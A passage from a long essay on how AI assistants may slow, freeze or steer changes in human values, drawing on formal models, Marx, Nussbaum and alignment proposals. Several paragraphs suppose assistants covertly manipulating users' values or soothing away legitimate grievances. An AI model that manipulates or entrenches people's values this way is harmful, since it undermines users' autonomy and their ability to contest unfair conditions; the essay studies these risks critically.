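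A step has no fixed length, so forty steps could be forty weeks or forty years. In the German surveys, the gap between East and West on whether the state should look after the sick closed by a little under 1% of its size per year. If that rate is typical and a step is a year, $w$ is very roughly 0.009, and even without assistants, values would trail steadily changing conditions by more than a century.

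The formula also assumes that conditions move steadily in one direction, while in the simulations they drift at random. Random steps partly cancel, so values lag behind less. Under the same rules, without the noise, the typical distance from $E$ would be about 0.0085 with the assistant's influence and 0.0064 without it, so the assistant would add a third to the lag instead of doubling it. The assumption of steady movement suits a long trend such as American approval of working wives, which rose for ninety years, but it would overstate the problem for opinions that drift at random.

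### Why more influence always does harm in this model

Tomašev and colleagues assume that people do best when their values match $E$. They also assume that people hand some of their affairs to the assistant, which acts on its record $M$. If $P$ is the share they hand over, the total error under steady drift is

$$(1-P)L^2 + P\left(L + \frac{v}{\lambda}\right)^2,$$

because the record is $v/\lambda$ further behind than the user. Their theorem is that this error rises with $\alpha$, whatever the other settings. The proof is short. $P$ depends only on how far apart the user and the record are, and that distance, $v/\lambda$, doesn't involve $\alpha$. $L$ does rise with $\alpha$, so both terms rise too. The best level of influence is as close to zero as possible.

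The result is correct, but it depends mostly on the model's assumption that the assistant can only pull people backwards while conditions move forwards. Real assistants also tell people about job openings, new laws and how other families manage, which might help them adapt faster. If using an assistant doubled $w$ from 0.05 to 0.1, the lag with the default influence would be 0.04, the same as with no influence. Tomašev and colleagues consider only the opposite possibility, that people learn about conditions from the assistant's outdated record. If half of what people learned about conditions came from that record, the lag would be 0.18.

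The harm is also small at the default settings. On a scale where a perfect fit scores 1, the formulas give about 0.993 with no influence from the assistant and 0.980 with the default amount. Users would hardly notice, and would keep using the assistant more than 99% of the time, because usage depends on whether it agrees with them, not on whether either is up to date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

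### Sudden shocks and lock-in

The damage is larger when conditions change suddenly. In one set of simulations, Tomašev and colleagues moved $E$ by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as the assistants' influence increased, and much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1. In another, they applied a shock of 1.5 to two populations. The population with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, but the one with $\alpha = 0.5$ was still badly adapted when the simulation stopped 120 steps later, and its members still relied heavily on their assistants.

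Tomašev and colleagues prove in an appendix that the effects of any single shock fade whatever the settings, so this is not permanent lock-in. From their equations, with the default $\lambda$ and $w$, half of the gap closes after about 14 steps with no influence, 25 steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 80 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$. After 120 steps, the strongly influenced population would still have 37% of the gap to close. The model therefore shows a long delay, which becomes a lasting condition only if new shocks keep arriving before people have recovered from the last one.

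Lock-in goes deeper if institutions follow what people value. Tomašev and colleagues add this in an extension, where $E$ responds both to an outside push, such as new technology, and to the population's average values. If $v_0$ is the speed the outside push alone would produce and $\kappa$ is how fast institutions respond to people, conditions change at a speed of

$$\frac{v_0}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

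With $\kappa = 0.05$ and the other settings as before, society changes at half of $v_0$ without the assistants' influence and at a third of $v_0$ with it, but the lag only grows from 0.020 to 0.027. People would seem nearly as well suited to their conditions as before, because those conditions would also be changing more slowly. An official who monitored only how well people fitted in would miss most of the assistants' effect.

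Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a feedback loop that can produce permanent lock-in. People estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an assistant that pools everyone's beliefs. Each person treats the assistant's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion. They therefore count that opinion twice, become more confident, and pass the extra confidence back to the assistant. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if the number of people, multiplied by the weight the assistant gives each person and the weight each person gives the assistant, is above 1. For a hundred people, it is enough for both weights to be just over 0.1, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each voice in a bigger group.

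The two models differ on permanence because they make different assumptions about experience. In Tomašev's model, experience always has the same weight, $w$, so it eventually prevails. In Qiu's, confidence can grow so fast that new observations have almost no effect. Neither assumption seems right for everyone. Qiu's model also concerns beliefs about questions that have a true answer, and many questions of value may not have one.

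The evidence for Qiu's loop is suggestive at best. In a simulation, a hundred agents run by a small language model started with varied opinions from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an authority that only summarised the group's views. On each of the four topics, their opinions ended up clustered towards one extreme, but agents instructed to trust an authority are weak evidence about how people behave. Qiu and colleagues also analysed about 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. In messages about morality, politics or religion, the range of concepts narrowed over time among users of GPT-4 and widened among users of GPT-3.5. The range began to shrink faster when new versions were introduced. Among the heaviest users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity, but only two did so clearly. A narrower range of concepts doesn't imply a narrower range of opinions, since people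 who talk only about abortion can still disagree about it.

### Marx and the idea of a lag

The idea that values lag behind material change is much older than these models. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx wrote that changes in a society's economic foundation transform its law, politics and ideas "sooner or later". The American sociologist William Ogburn later called such delays cultural lag. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, his hypothesis was popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, although critics objected that it was subjective, since someone has to decide what a culture ought to have adjusted to. *Cultural Lag* adds that culture can also change before material conditions do.

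Both objections apply to $E$. The programmer sets $E$ in a simulation, but nobody in 1936 could have looked up the best attitude to working wives, and Americans who disagreed about that attitude would have disagreed about where $E$ was.

Marx and Tomašev agree that values follow changing conditions with a delay. But Marx's account includes three things that the model lacks or treats very differently, and each could alter its results. The calculations below are inferences from the model's equations and use invented numbers.

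**Classes with opposed interests.** Tomašev and colleagues allow groups to have different best values. If the groups influence each other strongly enough, everyone drifts to an average that may suit nobody. But no group in the model gains by changing what another group values. Marx and Engels wrote in *The German Ideology* that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas," because the class that owns the means of material production also controls the means of producing ideas. Today those means would include AI systems.

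In another of Tomašev's extensions, developers give every assistant the same fixed list of values, which also pulls on its record of the user. Suppose $+1$ suits owners and $-1$ suits workers, conditions don't change, neighbours have no effect, and the fixed list pulls on the record as strongly as the user does. Tomašev and colleagues worked through a neutral list, at 0. With the default settings, both classes would then end up halfway to the middle, owners at $+0.5$ and workers at $-0.5$. If the list is $+1$ instead, owners stay at $+1$ and workers end up at 0, halfway between what suits them and what suits the owners. Unlike the effect of a shock, the gap between where workers end up and what suits them doesn't fade over time. Updating the record more often would reduce the gap but never remove it.

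Tomašev's basic model always returns to the same state, but in other models power can also make the outcome depend on where a society starts. *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions* (Bisin and Verdier, 2024) models societies in which the values of elites and civil society change together with institutions, and these societies can settle in more than one state. In one example, the elite consists of aristocrats, who like leisure and live off taxes on workers, and a bourgeoisie, who have the same tastes as workers but more money. If the bourgeoisie is strong enough, it gives workers some control over taxes. The workers then work harder, aristocrats have less reason to bring up their children as aristocrats, and reform makes further reform more likely. If the bourgeoisie is too weak, the society can remain stuck with the old institutions.

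A subordinate class may fail to end an unequal custom even when it is large and resists deliberately. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, study customs that keep classes or sexes unequal for long periods even though they are inefficient and no formal institution supports them. In their model people sometimes reject a custom on purpose, whereas in Tomašev's they stray from it only by accident. For these customs to persist in the paper's 2017 draft, rejection must be deliberate enough and the lower class must be large enough compared with the elite, probably because a few people can reach a tipping point together more easily than many can.

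Marx and Engels wrote that "circumstances make men just as much as men make circumstances". Tomašev's basic model includes only the effect of circumstances on people. The extension in which institutions respond to people adds some influence in the other direction, but people can only slow a change that began elsewhere, because their values always lag behind $E$. Marx expected people to start changes as well. In the 1859 text, the productive forces come into conflict with the property relations around them, and people become conscious of the conflict and "fight it out".

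This could reverse the assistant's effect. Suppose a weaver in a new mill has an assistant that keeps reminding her of the hours her mother worked at home. By the model's standard, the assistant harms her because it delays her adjustment to the mill. On Marx's view, her failure to adjust might lead her to join the workers' association, and if enough weavers join, the hours change. A population that adapted to the mill immediately would have the smallest possible lag and no reason to organize. But memory can also make people defend the old order, so a model would need a rule for when discontent leads to action and in which direction.

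The model also leaves out births and deaths, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge is reasonable only within a generation. Children have no past values for an assistant to preserve, so new generations would weaken the lock-in, unless their assistants started from what their parents had valued.

In the model, people do best when their values match their conditions, whatever those conditions are. Marx and Engels attacked a similar idea in Feuerbach, who had written that a creature's way of life is the one in which its essence feels satisfied. They replied that the essence of a freshwater fish may be the water of a river, but not after a factory has filled the river with dye. They objected to treating such a misfit as an unavoidable misfortune that the fish, or millions of discontented workers, must bear quietly. In Tomašev's basic model, the only remedy is a change in values, so the fish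 would recover from the shock of the polluted river by learning to value the dye.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that their model doesn't distinguish harmful changes from good ones, and they mention the erosion of human rights as a case where attachment to past values might protect people. For example, suppose people's needs stay at 0 while conditions move away from 0 at speed $v$. After $t$ steps, once the lag has settled, people's values are $vt - L$ away from their needs. A larger $\alpha$ increases $L$, so it now keeps people closer to what they need. The assistants and the people behave as before, but the theorem's conclusion reverses because the error is now measured from people's needs instead of their conditions.

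## How to judge a change in values if society forms them

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, a fish that learned to value the dye in its river would be doing well. People can adapt to bad conditions in much the same way. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. None of this struck her as wrong. She thought that was how things were and would stay, and she didn't waste time wishing for anything else.

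Suppose Jayamma had used an AI assistant that learned her preferences from what she said and did. It would have found no sign that she wanted equal pay and would probably have counted her as satisfied with her wages. Now suppose the younger women at the kiln come to resent their wages. Engineers could keep up with this change in values by retraining the women's assistants. But they still wouldn't know whether an assistant should encourage such a change, resist it or stay out of it.

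### The dilemma

Jayamma learned from the people around her to accept low wages. Someone who thinks she deserves better also learned that view somewhere, perhaps at a university in a richer country. If both views only reflect where they were learned, nobody has grounds to prefer either. For one to be better, there must be a standard to judge them by, and it seems that standard would have to come from outside any society.

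Sean Sayers, in *Marx (Key Ethical Thinkers)*, reports that analytical Marxists, who study Marx with the methods of analytic philosophy, raise this dilemma for Marx himself. Marx condemned capitalism, yet he treated moral ideas as products of their time. They conclude that he must have relied on values that hold for every society, even though he denied it. The philosopher Allen Wood drew the opposite conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his reading, Marx's theory provides no standard outside an economic system for judging whether that system is just. A person could call a theft at the kiln unjust, because capitalism has rules against theft, but could not call capitalism itself unjust.

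Engineers can't avoid the dilemma by giving people whatever they want, because the system may have helped to produce those wants. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) says that satisfying such preferences "shapes people rather than serving them". Nussbaum cites the legal theorist Cass Sunstein, who makes the same point about law. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, so laws about who owns what also affect what people say things are worth.

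### Needs and powers that every society shares

One possible standard for judging a change in values is human nature. If people have some constant needs and powers, as Geras and Byron take Marx to believe, a critic can use these to judge any society. A society that frustrates these powers produces what Marx called alienation. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists four kinds of separation that he found in factory work: workers do not control what they make, they do not control how they make it, they come to treat other people as mere means, and they cannot use their own capacities for community and creative work.

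The encyclopedia also distinguishes subjective alienation, in which people feel estranged, from objective alienation, in which they fail to develop their essential powers whether or not they notice. An assistant that learns from complaints and choices could detect subjective alienation but would miss objective alienation in anyone who felt fine.

Marx and Engels described such people in *The Holy Family* (1845). They wrote that owners and workers suffer the same estrangement, but that the owners feel "at ease" in it and even "strengthened" by it. A contented mill owner could therefore be living badly by Marx's standard and still give an assistant the highest rating every day. Marx and Engels expected workers to react differently. In a passage that Byron quotes, they say the contradiction between the workers' human nature and their condition of life necessarily drives them to indignation.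 Marx's distinction allows for a worker like Jayamma, who felt no indignation, but he seems not to have expected many like her.

The appeal to constant needs works best when the needs are bodily. In the desert near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, India, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. A doctor could have diagnosed their malnutrition without asking what they wanted.

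Nussbaum also reports a survey that the economist Amartya Sen used to make this point. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, researchers near Calcutta asked people about their health. Among widowers, 45.6% called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, even though widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Some widows may have been unwilling to complain to a stranger, and Nussbaum adds that men used to being looked after may have complained more than usual. Still, a planner who relied on these answers would almost certainly have sent doctors to the wrong people.

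The concept of alienation is less helpful for judging Jayamma's wages. By Byron's standard, people flourish when they produce freely and creatively for one another, and heavy labour under a kiln owner's orders falls short of that for men as well as women. Equal pay would not change this, since alienated work can be well paid. To object to the unequal wage, a critic needs a principle of justice. According to Sayers, Geras found in Marx the principle that it violates moral equality if some people's efforts go unrewarded while others benefit without making any effort. This applies quite well to Jayamma's husband. But the principle is about how people should treat each other, and a list of human needs and powers doesn't establish it.

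A part of human nature can also be constant without being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical theorist who believes that humans are solitary and selfish by nature. This theorist could agree with Marx that capitalist work isolates people and still deny that it alienates them. Byron concludes only that if creative and social production is the hallmark of human nature, and if it is good for that nature to flourish, then a society that perverts it needs to change. People probably also have an enduring capacity to humiliate one another, and nobody thinks a good society would develop it. So anyone who uses this standard has to choose which powers matter, and can't justify the choice just by showing that a power is constant.

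### Criticism from inside a society

Sayers thinks that critics of capitalism don't need a timeless standard. The dilemma wrongly assumes that a society teaches all its members to approve of it. Real societies contain people and groups in conflict, and some of the values they produce oppose the existing order, so a critic can be as much a product of society as the things she criticises. For example, people whose values came from early capitalism saw feudal ranks and privileges as unjust. As the conditions for a new kind of society develop, people come to see the inequalities of capitalism as unjust too.

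Needs can also provide a standard even if they change over time. Sayers accepts that everyone needs food, but he argues that Marx also condemned capitalism for failing to meet needs it had created. On this view, a need is a true one if people in that society have to satisfy it to live a minimally decent social life and be happy. In 1200, someone who could not read could take a full part in village life. The same person would be badly off in a country where every job, clinic and court uses written forms, so literacy is a true need there even though the need is new.

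Jayamma's society contained a standard by which her wages were wrong, even though she didn't apply it, so an objection to them need not come from an outsider. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad who made videos with other self-employed women. Datania said in 1992 that when poor women saw women like themselves do something new, they gained the confidence to try to make changes. Decades earlier Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, had written from a British prison that colonial rule gave Indians the mentality of a good country-house servant. Both were Indians criticising habits of deference they had seen around them.

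But the kiln owner's values came from the same society, so Sayers needs a reason to prefer Datania's. He argues that history makes progress because each form of society resolves conflicts that the previous one could not. Geras objected that if "progress" just means whatever comes next, there is no reason to welcome it, and if it means improvement, someone has to defend the values used to judge it. Sayers replies by comparing Marxism to medicine. Doctors study facts about the body, but they also aim at health, and this aim is not merely their preference because it comes from the nature of the body itself.

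The comparison shows that facts and aims can belong together, but it works because people in very different societies need roughly the same things for their bodies to be healthy. Used this way, it relies on the constant human nature that Sayers wanted to do without. He also can't rely on where history is going, because he accepts that what will happen is not necessarily what ought to happen, and communism has so far not replaced capitalism in the way Marx expected.

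Sayers also considers the philosopher Sandra Harding's suggestion that some social positions give a better view than others. People at the bottom have less to gain from defending the existing order, so their outlook may be less distorted. That is plausible in many cases, but Jayamma was near the bottom and accepted the order anyway. A lifetime of getting used to an arrangement can also distort people's outlook, even if they have no stake in it.

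AI could also undermine a standard that depends on conflict. Suppose the women's AI assistants reminded them how patient their mothers were, and this made every woman at the kiln as accepting as Jayamma. The wages would be as unequal as before, but nobody there would object. If the same thing happened across the country, a critic who looked for a standard in the conflicts of Indian society would find much less conflict to draw on. Sayers's approach therefore gives us a reason to protect disagreement, even when it makes people unhappy, from AI systems that are good at soothing them.

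### How a preference arose and what it costs

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because better options were out of reach. The philosopher Jon Elster, whose account Nussbaum summarises, took the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes he wants and decides they are sour. Elster thinks adaptive preferences are a poor basis for public decisions because of how they arise, through a process that people neither choose nor notice. He separates them from deliberate changes to one's own character and from changes that come from learning and experience. What people learn usually stays with them, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the available options are reversed. For example, a man might prefer the country while he lives there, then prefer the city once he has moved there.

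Jayamma doesn't fit the fable, because nothing suggests that she ever wanted equal pay and gave up on it. Elster also proposed a test that can rule out necessity as the source of a preference. If a person wants something and is free both to have it and not to have it, necessity can't have shaped the want. Jayamma was not free to earn a man's wage, so the test can't rule out that necessity shaped her acceptance of a woman's wage. But that doesn't show that anything is wrong with her preference.

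Nussbaum's main objection is that many adaptive preferences are harmless. Children who want to fly like birds drop the idea, and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people with that ambition sensibly adjust it to what they can do. These changes have the same structure as the fox's. Jayamma's case is worse because of what she went without, and Nussbaum argues that saying so requires an account of what people have a right to expect.

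Her own account lists central capabilities, things people should be able to do or have whatever else they want from life, such as adequate food, literacy, bodily safety and equal political rights. When a society chooses its basic principles, a preference for something on the list counts even if habit produced it, but a habit-formed preference against it does not. To limit the paternalism in this, she makes the capability the goal and leaves its use to the individual, so Jayamma should be able to compete for promotion without being made to apply.

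Nussbaum openly relies on her list as the standard, rather than claiming that a neutral inspection of how preferences formed would sort the good ones from the bad. People who reject the list will say she has assumed what she needed to prove. She answers by appealing to people's considered moral judgements and to what they want after trying the alternative. For example, the women near Mahabubnagar began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor after the government programme. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered, "We are cleaner now", and she reports that they would not have chosen to go back.

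The women's approval is some evidence, but it is weak by itself, because Bob also approved of his conversion to conspiracy theories once it was complete. But clean water prevents disease whether or not anyone believes it does, so the women's new preferences had support that did not come from the programme's influence on them. Nobody can test political equality in a laboratory, so the case for it depends more on the argument for the list.

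Nussbaum may also have found more deformed preferences than there were. The women near Mahabubnagar perhaps never preferred dirty water to clean. They had only known dirty water, and they asked for clean water once they learned it was possible. Jayamma would presumably have accepted a man's wage if the kiln had offered her one. In that case, she already preferred more money to less, and had adapted only her expectation of getting it. Gabriel notes that people's behaviour gives reliable information only about choices they face. The assistant would then be wrong to assume that users who don't mention an option are satisfied without it, and its designers could partly fix this by having it ask about options its users have never had.

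But Jayamma might have gladly taken the extra money without thinking anyone owed it to her. Nussbaum distinguishes recognising that one's situation is bad from recognising a right to a better one. Questions about hypothetical wages would reveal a good deal about the first but very little about the second. Gabriel quotes Sen on how people with little hope become reconciled to deprivation, and warns that an AI system that follows their preferences could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

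### Ideology and what models learn

Elster and Nussbaum write mainly about what happens to a person's preferences, while Marx's idea of ideology concerns beliefs that a whole society shares. In the sense most relevant here, ideology is a set of widely held ideas that help keep a social order stable by misrepresenting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a typical example presents an arrangement that people made, and could change, as natural or necessary. Jayamma's belief that wages at the kiln would always be unequal looks like an example.

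Silence about injustice is not enough to show ideology, though. The encyclopedia lists other reasons people put up with a bad arrangement: they have to earn a living, they may doubt that any alternative would work, protest can harm them, and it is hard to organise. A woman with children to feed might say nothing about her wages while knowing they were unfair. Nussbaum talked with Jayamma and concluded that she lacked the idea that anyone was wronging her. An assistant that noticed only the absence of complaints could not have told the two women apart.

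A language model learns from a society's writing and from ratings by that society's members, so it may learn ideology too. In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) proposes that most large models express what Marxists call the dominant ideology. He argues that companies train nearly all of them for profit and have an interest in ideas that favour capitalism. He adds that people take the models to be neutral because those ideas are widespread, and recalls friends and professors advising him to ask a language model for an unbiased opinion.

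This proposal claims that models reproduce the common ideas of the society that trained them, and that those ideas are misleading and benefit its dominant class. Talkie's verdicts on marriage and race are good evidence for the first claim. Kronlund-Drouault trained GPT-2 on Trotskyist writing and measured the distances between words that he says he picked by hand. He says a smaller distance should mean a closer meaning. The distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385, and the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345. The result shows that political text can change a model's associations, but it doesn't show what ordinary text does.

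Kronlund-Drouault's evidence that models serve the dominant class is much weaker. He reports that models from the French company Mistral are slightly to the left of the GPT and Claude models, which he attributes to French politics. But he used other language models as judges, and he acknowledges that these have biases of their own. If all the judges shared the dominant ideology, they would rate it as politically neutral. He also mentions Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk created to oppose models he found too "woke". If very rich owners build models with conflicting politics, it is harder to believe that models express the outlook of a single class. Kronlund-Drouault concedes that his simple version of the theory fails to explain conflicts over gender. A Marxist could answer that the owners disagree about gender but agree about who should own companies. A better test would therefore compare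 models' answers to questions about wages and property, and check those answers against evidence that doesn't come from another model.

The data also contains dissent. Kronlund-Drouault used Marxist texts for his experiments because so much good Marxist writing is available for free, and developers who train on large collections of text almost certainly include some of it. That weakens the idea that models learn only the dominant view. But their default answers may still favor that view, because training on pooled ratings works much like a vote. If nine out of ten raters in Jayamma's district thought the wages were normal, a model trained on their ratings would learn to call them normal, even if its training data included every pamphlet on equal pay.

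Elster objected to Marx's theory of ideology on the grounds that an idea's benefit to the ruling class doesn't explain why people believe it unless something connects the benefit to the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds two possible connections in Marx's writings: owners control the press, and people want stories that justify their place in society. The connection through ownership is easier to trace with language models, because companies choose the training text, write the instructions for raters and decide which version to release. So researchers can investigate whether an idea in a model came from the public's writing or the company's choices, which historians usually can't do for the beliefs of a nineteenth-century mill town.

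### When is a change of values legitimate?

Some writers on alignment try to avoid arguments about which values are best by looking at how people came to hold them. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She considers a change more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can slow, stop or reverse it. In her example, a man suspects that there is something worthwhile in jazz and spends weeks listening until he loves it, while a woman comes to love it because a cult has manipulated and drugged her. Only the man's change is legitimate. Someone who grew obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system kept playing it would be somewhere in between.

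At the kiln, an assistant could tell Jayamma what the men earn, answer her questions and drop the subject when she asked. If she then came to resent her wages, the change would pass Ammann's test. If the assistant secretly spent weeks trying to make her resentful, the change would fail, even if she got a raise as a result. The assistant could also do wrong by never mentioning equal pay because she had shown no interest in it. That could prevent a legitimate change, and a system that only follows recorded preferences would do it by default.

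To use such a test, engineers need to know why someone's values changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* makes the same distinction between legitimate and illegitimate changes, but its participants' choices could not show whether a given change was legitimate.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran set limits on inner conflict and later regret, but these limits would help Jayamma no more than they helped Bob. She seems to have had little inner conflict over her wages, and she might well have approved of her working life at the kiln if she looked back on it.

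*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* sets stricter requirements, which increase with a system's power over what people want. The system needs their reflective endorsement, disclosure, a way for them to contest what it does, reversibility, and measures of well-being that don't depend on their preferences. An independent measure of well-being might have detected malnutrition near Mahabubnagar. Reversibility is harder to require, because people usually can't unlearn things. Elster treats lasting change as a sign of learning, and considers a preference more likely to be adaptive if it reverses when circumstances change. A rule that favoured reversible changes in values would therefore favour the wrong ones. It makes more sense to require that people can end the system's influence on them while keeping what they have learned.

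All of these tests work only if a person can direct changes in her own values. But Jayamma didn't direct the process that taught her to accept low wages, and nobody directs their own childhood. If legitimacy required self-direction from the start, no one would have any legitimate values. If upbringing is an exception, somebody has to say what a good upbringing is. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and other institutions deliberately teach fairness, tolerance and self-control, and regard this as their duty. A school that taught girls to expect less than boys would also be shaping its pupils deliberately, but it would differ in what it taught.

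The tests also assume that self-direction is valuable. Many people have valued obedience to God or to their parents more, and Sayers would say that the high value many modern societies give to self-direction has a history, as other values do. That doesn't discredit self-direction, but an engineer who adopts a process test has already taken a position on some of the values in dispute.

Nussbaum argues that any acceptable procedure for sorting preferences will contain so many moral assumptions that it amounts to an account of what is good. Jayamma's case suggests Nussbaum is largely right. For Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay to count as her own choice, she would have to know what the men earned, be able to imagine earning it herself, and be able to refuse the kiln's terms without her children going hungry.

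## Alignment targets that allow values to change

Jayamma might have wanted something different from life if she had known more about the alternatives. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to work on alignment, proposed an AI that would work out what everyone would want if they knew more. Other proposals have followed, all of which allow for values that change. But an AI system still needs a target, so each proposal keeps something fixed, such as a procedure, a list of needs or an authority that can rewrite the rules. If Marx was right that social relations form people's ideas, those relations may also have formed the ideas behind the fixed part.

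### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky starts with a woman choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She guesses that it is in box A, but it is in box B. She will choose A, but in a plain sense she wants B. Yudkowsky calls this second want her volition. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would need more agreement to steer people into a narrower future.

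Knowing more can settle a disagreement without changing anyone's values. The two societies gave a young man opposite advice about the farm and the city because one put a weight of 0.6 on security and 0.4 on self-direction, and the other did the reverse. If both learn that city life is safer than they thought, so that the city scores 5 for security instead of 3, the first society's total for the city rises to $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 8 = 6.2$. That beats the farm's 6.0, so the first society now prefers the city, as the second already did. But if the true score is only 4, the first society's total for the city is 5.6, and the two will go on disagreeing however much they learn about farms and cities.

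Yudkowsky has to rely on the part about growing up to bring the weights together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why more information would not be enough. An AI can sensibly aim at what people would want if they were better informed, but when values change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience, the later values need not be better informed than the earlier ones.

A programmer who simulates people growing up must give them parents, schools, jobs and some system of property. If Inglehart was right that secure childhoods lead people to care more about self-direction, the young man would tend to choose the city after a prosperous simulated childhood and the farm after a poor one. The programmer's choice of childhood would then largely determine the answer. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem, and wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would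 want it to. But the AI would need an initial procedure to work out what way that is, and people living now would have to write it.

Nobody can run the extrapolation to see whether different societies would converge. East and West Germans, who have lived under the same laws since 1990, are about the closest historical example of two populations growing up together. In 2017, they were still ten points apart on whether the state should look after the sick. This is weak evidence against convergence, since extrapolated people would have far longer than 27 years and would reason better than anyone does now. On the moderate reading of Marx, we should expect extrapolated people to agree about basic needs, since hardly anyone who understood disease would want dirty water.

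Class conflict is less likely to disappear with better information. A mill owner and a weaver can both know exactly what a higher wage would do and still disagree, because one would pay it and the other would receive it. They might agree if they had both grown up in a society without classes, as Marx would probably have expected. But then the AI would be acting for people who have never existed, in a society that still has mills and owners. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should act only on agreement would prevent some of the worst results, but it would also stop the AI from doing anything about wages, leaving the existing ones in place.

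### Agreements about what an AI should do

An AI can also work without any theory of what people want overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it should follow norms suited to its social role, such as tutor, hiring tool or general assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those norms.

Role norms help most where preferences don't determine what an assistant should do. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and then ordered some. Her two rankings conflict, and neither determines which one the assistant should follow, but a norm could. People might agree, for example, that a good assistant reminds a user once of an earlier resolution and then does as she asks. That norm could stay the same even if Alice changed her mind every week. Because each role has its own norms, people could also correct a bad one without changing everything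 an AI does.

But roles are social relations of the kind Marx had in mind. The idea of a good assistant owes a lot to secretaries and servants, who did what their employers wanted and were discreet about it. In a grand house in 1900, masters and many servants could have agreed on what a good servant was. Nehru thought this kind of agreement was part of what was wrong with colonial rule. A norm for AI assistants modelled on it would belong to a particular period.

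A real advantage of norms is that people can renegotiate them when they start to look old-fashioned, but how well people do will depend on their bargaining power. Suppose the owner of Jayamma's kiln and the women who work there negotiated norms for a tool that sets wages. The women, unlike the owner, could not wait for a better deal, so the result would probably be close to the wages they already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want egalitarian or contractualist methods. Contractualists ask what principles people could reasonably accept, which can differ a great deal from what they would settle for. This deals with the unequal bargaining by assuming that the parties count equally, which the kiln owner might never have agreed to.

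Gabriel has long thought that the aim should be to find fair principles, which people could endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than true ones. *A Matter of Principle?*, which he wrote with Geoff Keeling, develops this view and criticises two common targets: human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling consider both incomplete where an AI system affects several parties, and they object that both give too little weight to the need to justify the system's actions to the people it affects. They would align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. People can repeat the process when their values change.

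The outcome depends heavily on which process people use. Gabriel's 2020 paper considered three: looking for principles that different cultures already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society; and combining people's views by voting or a similar method. These could give different answers about the kiln. The first would count against the women's wages, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes equal pay for equal work. The second probably would too, since nobody would agree to Jayamma's wage if they might turn out to be her. But if nine in ten people in the district thought the wages normal, a vote would keep them.

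Marx distrusted procedures that treat people as equals on paper. In the first volume of *Capital* he sarcastically described the labour market as a place where freedom, equality, property and Bentham rule, because worker and employer meet there as free and equal traders even though the worker has to sell. A fair process could have the same weakness. Jayamma may have an equal right to make a claim and still make none, because she has learned not to expect anything. Somebody could work out what she would claim if she had not learned this, but they would be doing the extrapolation that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do.

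Großmann accepts that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem, since people must now define a fair process. That is true, but defining a fair process may be a smaller problem than finding the correct values. People who will never agree about religion often agree that a judge should hear both sides, and they can use that agreement to live together.

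### Fixed values and fixed rules for changing them

Someone who distrusts procedures might prefer to fix a set of values general enough for everyone to share. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) start from Schwartz's values but concede that his scheme may overstate how universal they are. They would let the importance of each value change over time, and have people and AI systems negotiate when values conflict.

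They also give an example in which a shared value doesn't resolve a disagreement. One person defends a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, while another wants to close it because the pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to the same value, so an AI given only that value could not choose between them. Marx would have expected people's views to depend partly on whether they worked at the factory, owned it or lived downstream.

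Tzeng and Dignum usefully warn that AI systems meant to keep up with changing values could mistake a temporary compromise for a change in values. They imagine an employee who cares about honesty but whose manager tells her to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. An assistant that updated on her behaviour that week would conclude that she cared less about honesty. They want AI systems to reason over longer periods and recognise such compromises as temporary. But if the manager gives the same order every month for ten years, the compromise has become a condition of her job, and her values may well have changed to fit it. The assistant would need to notice when they changed, even though her behaviour would look the same before and after.

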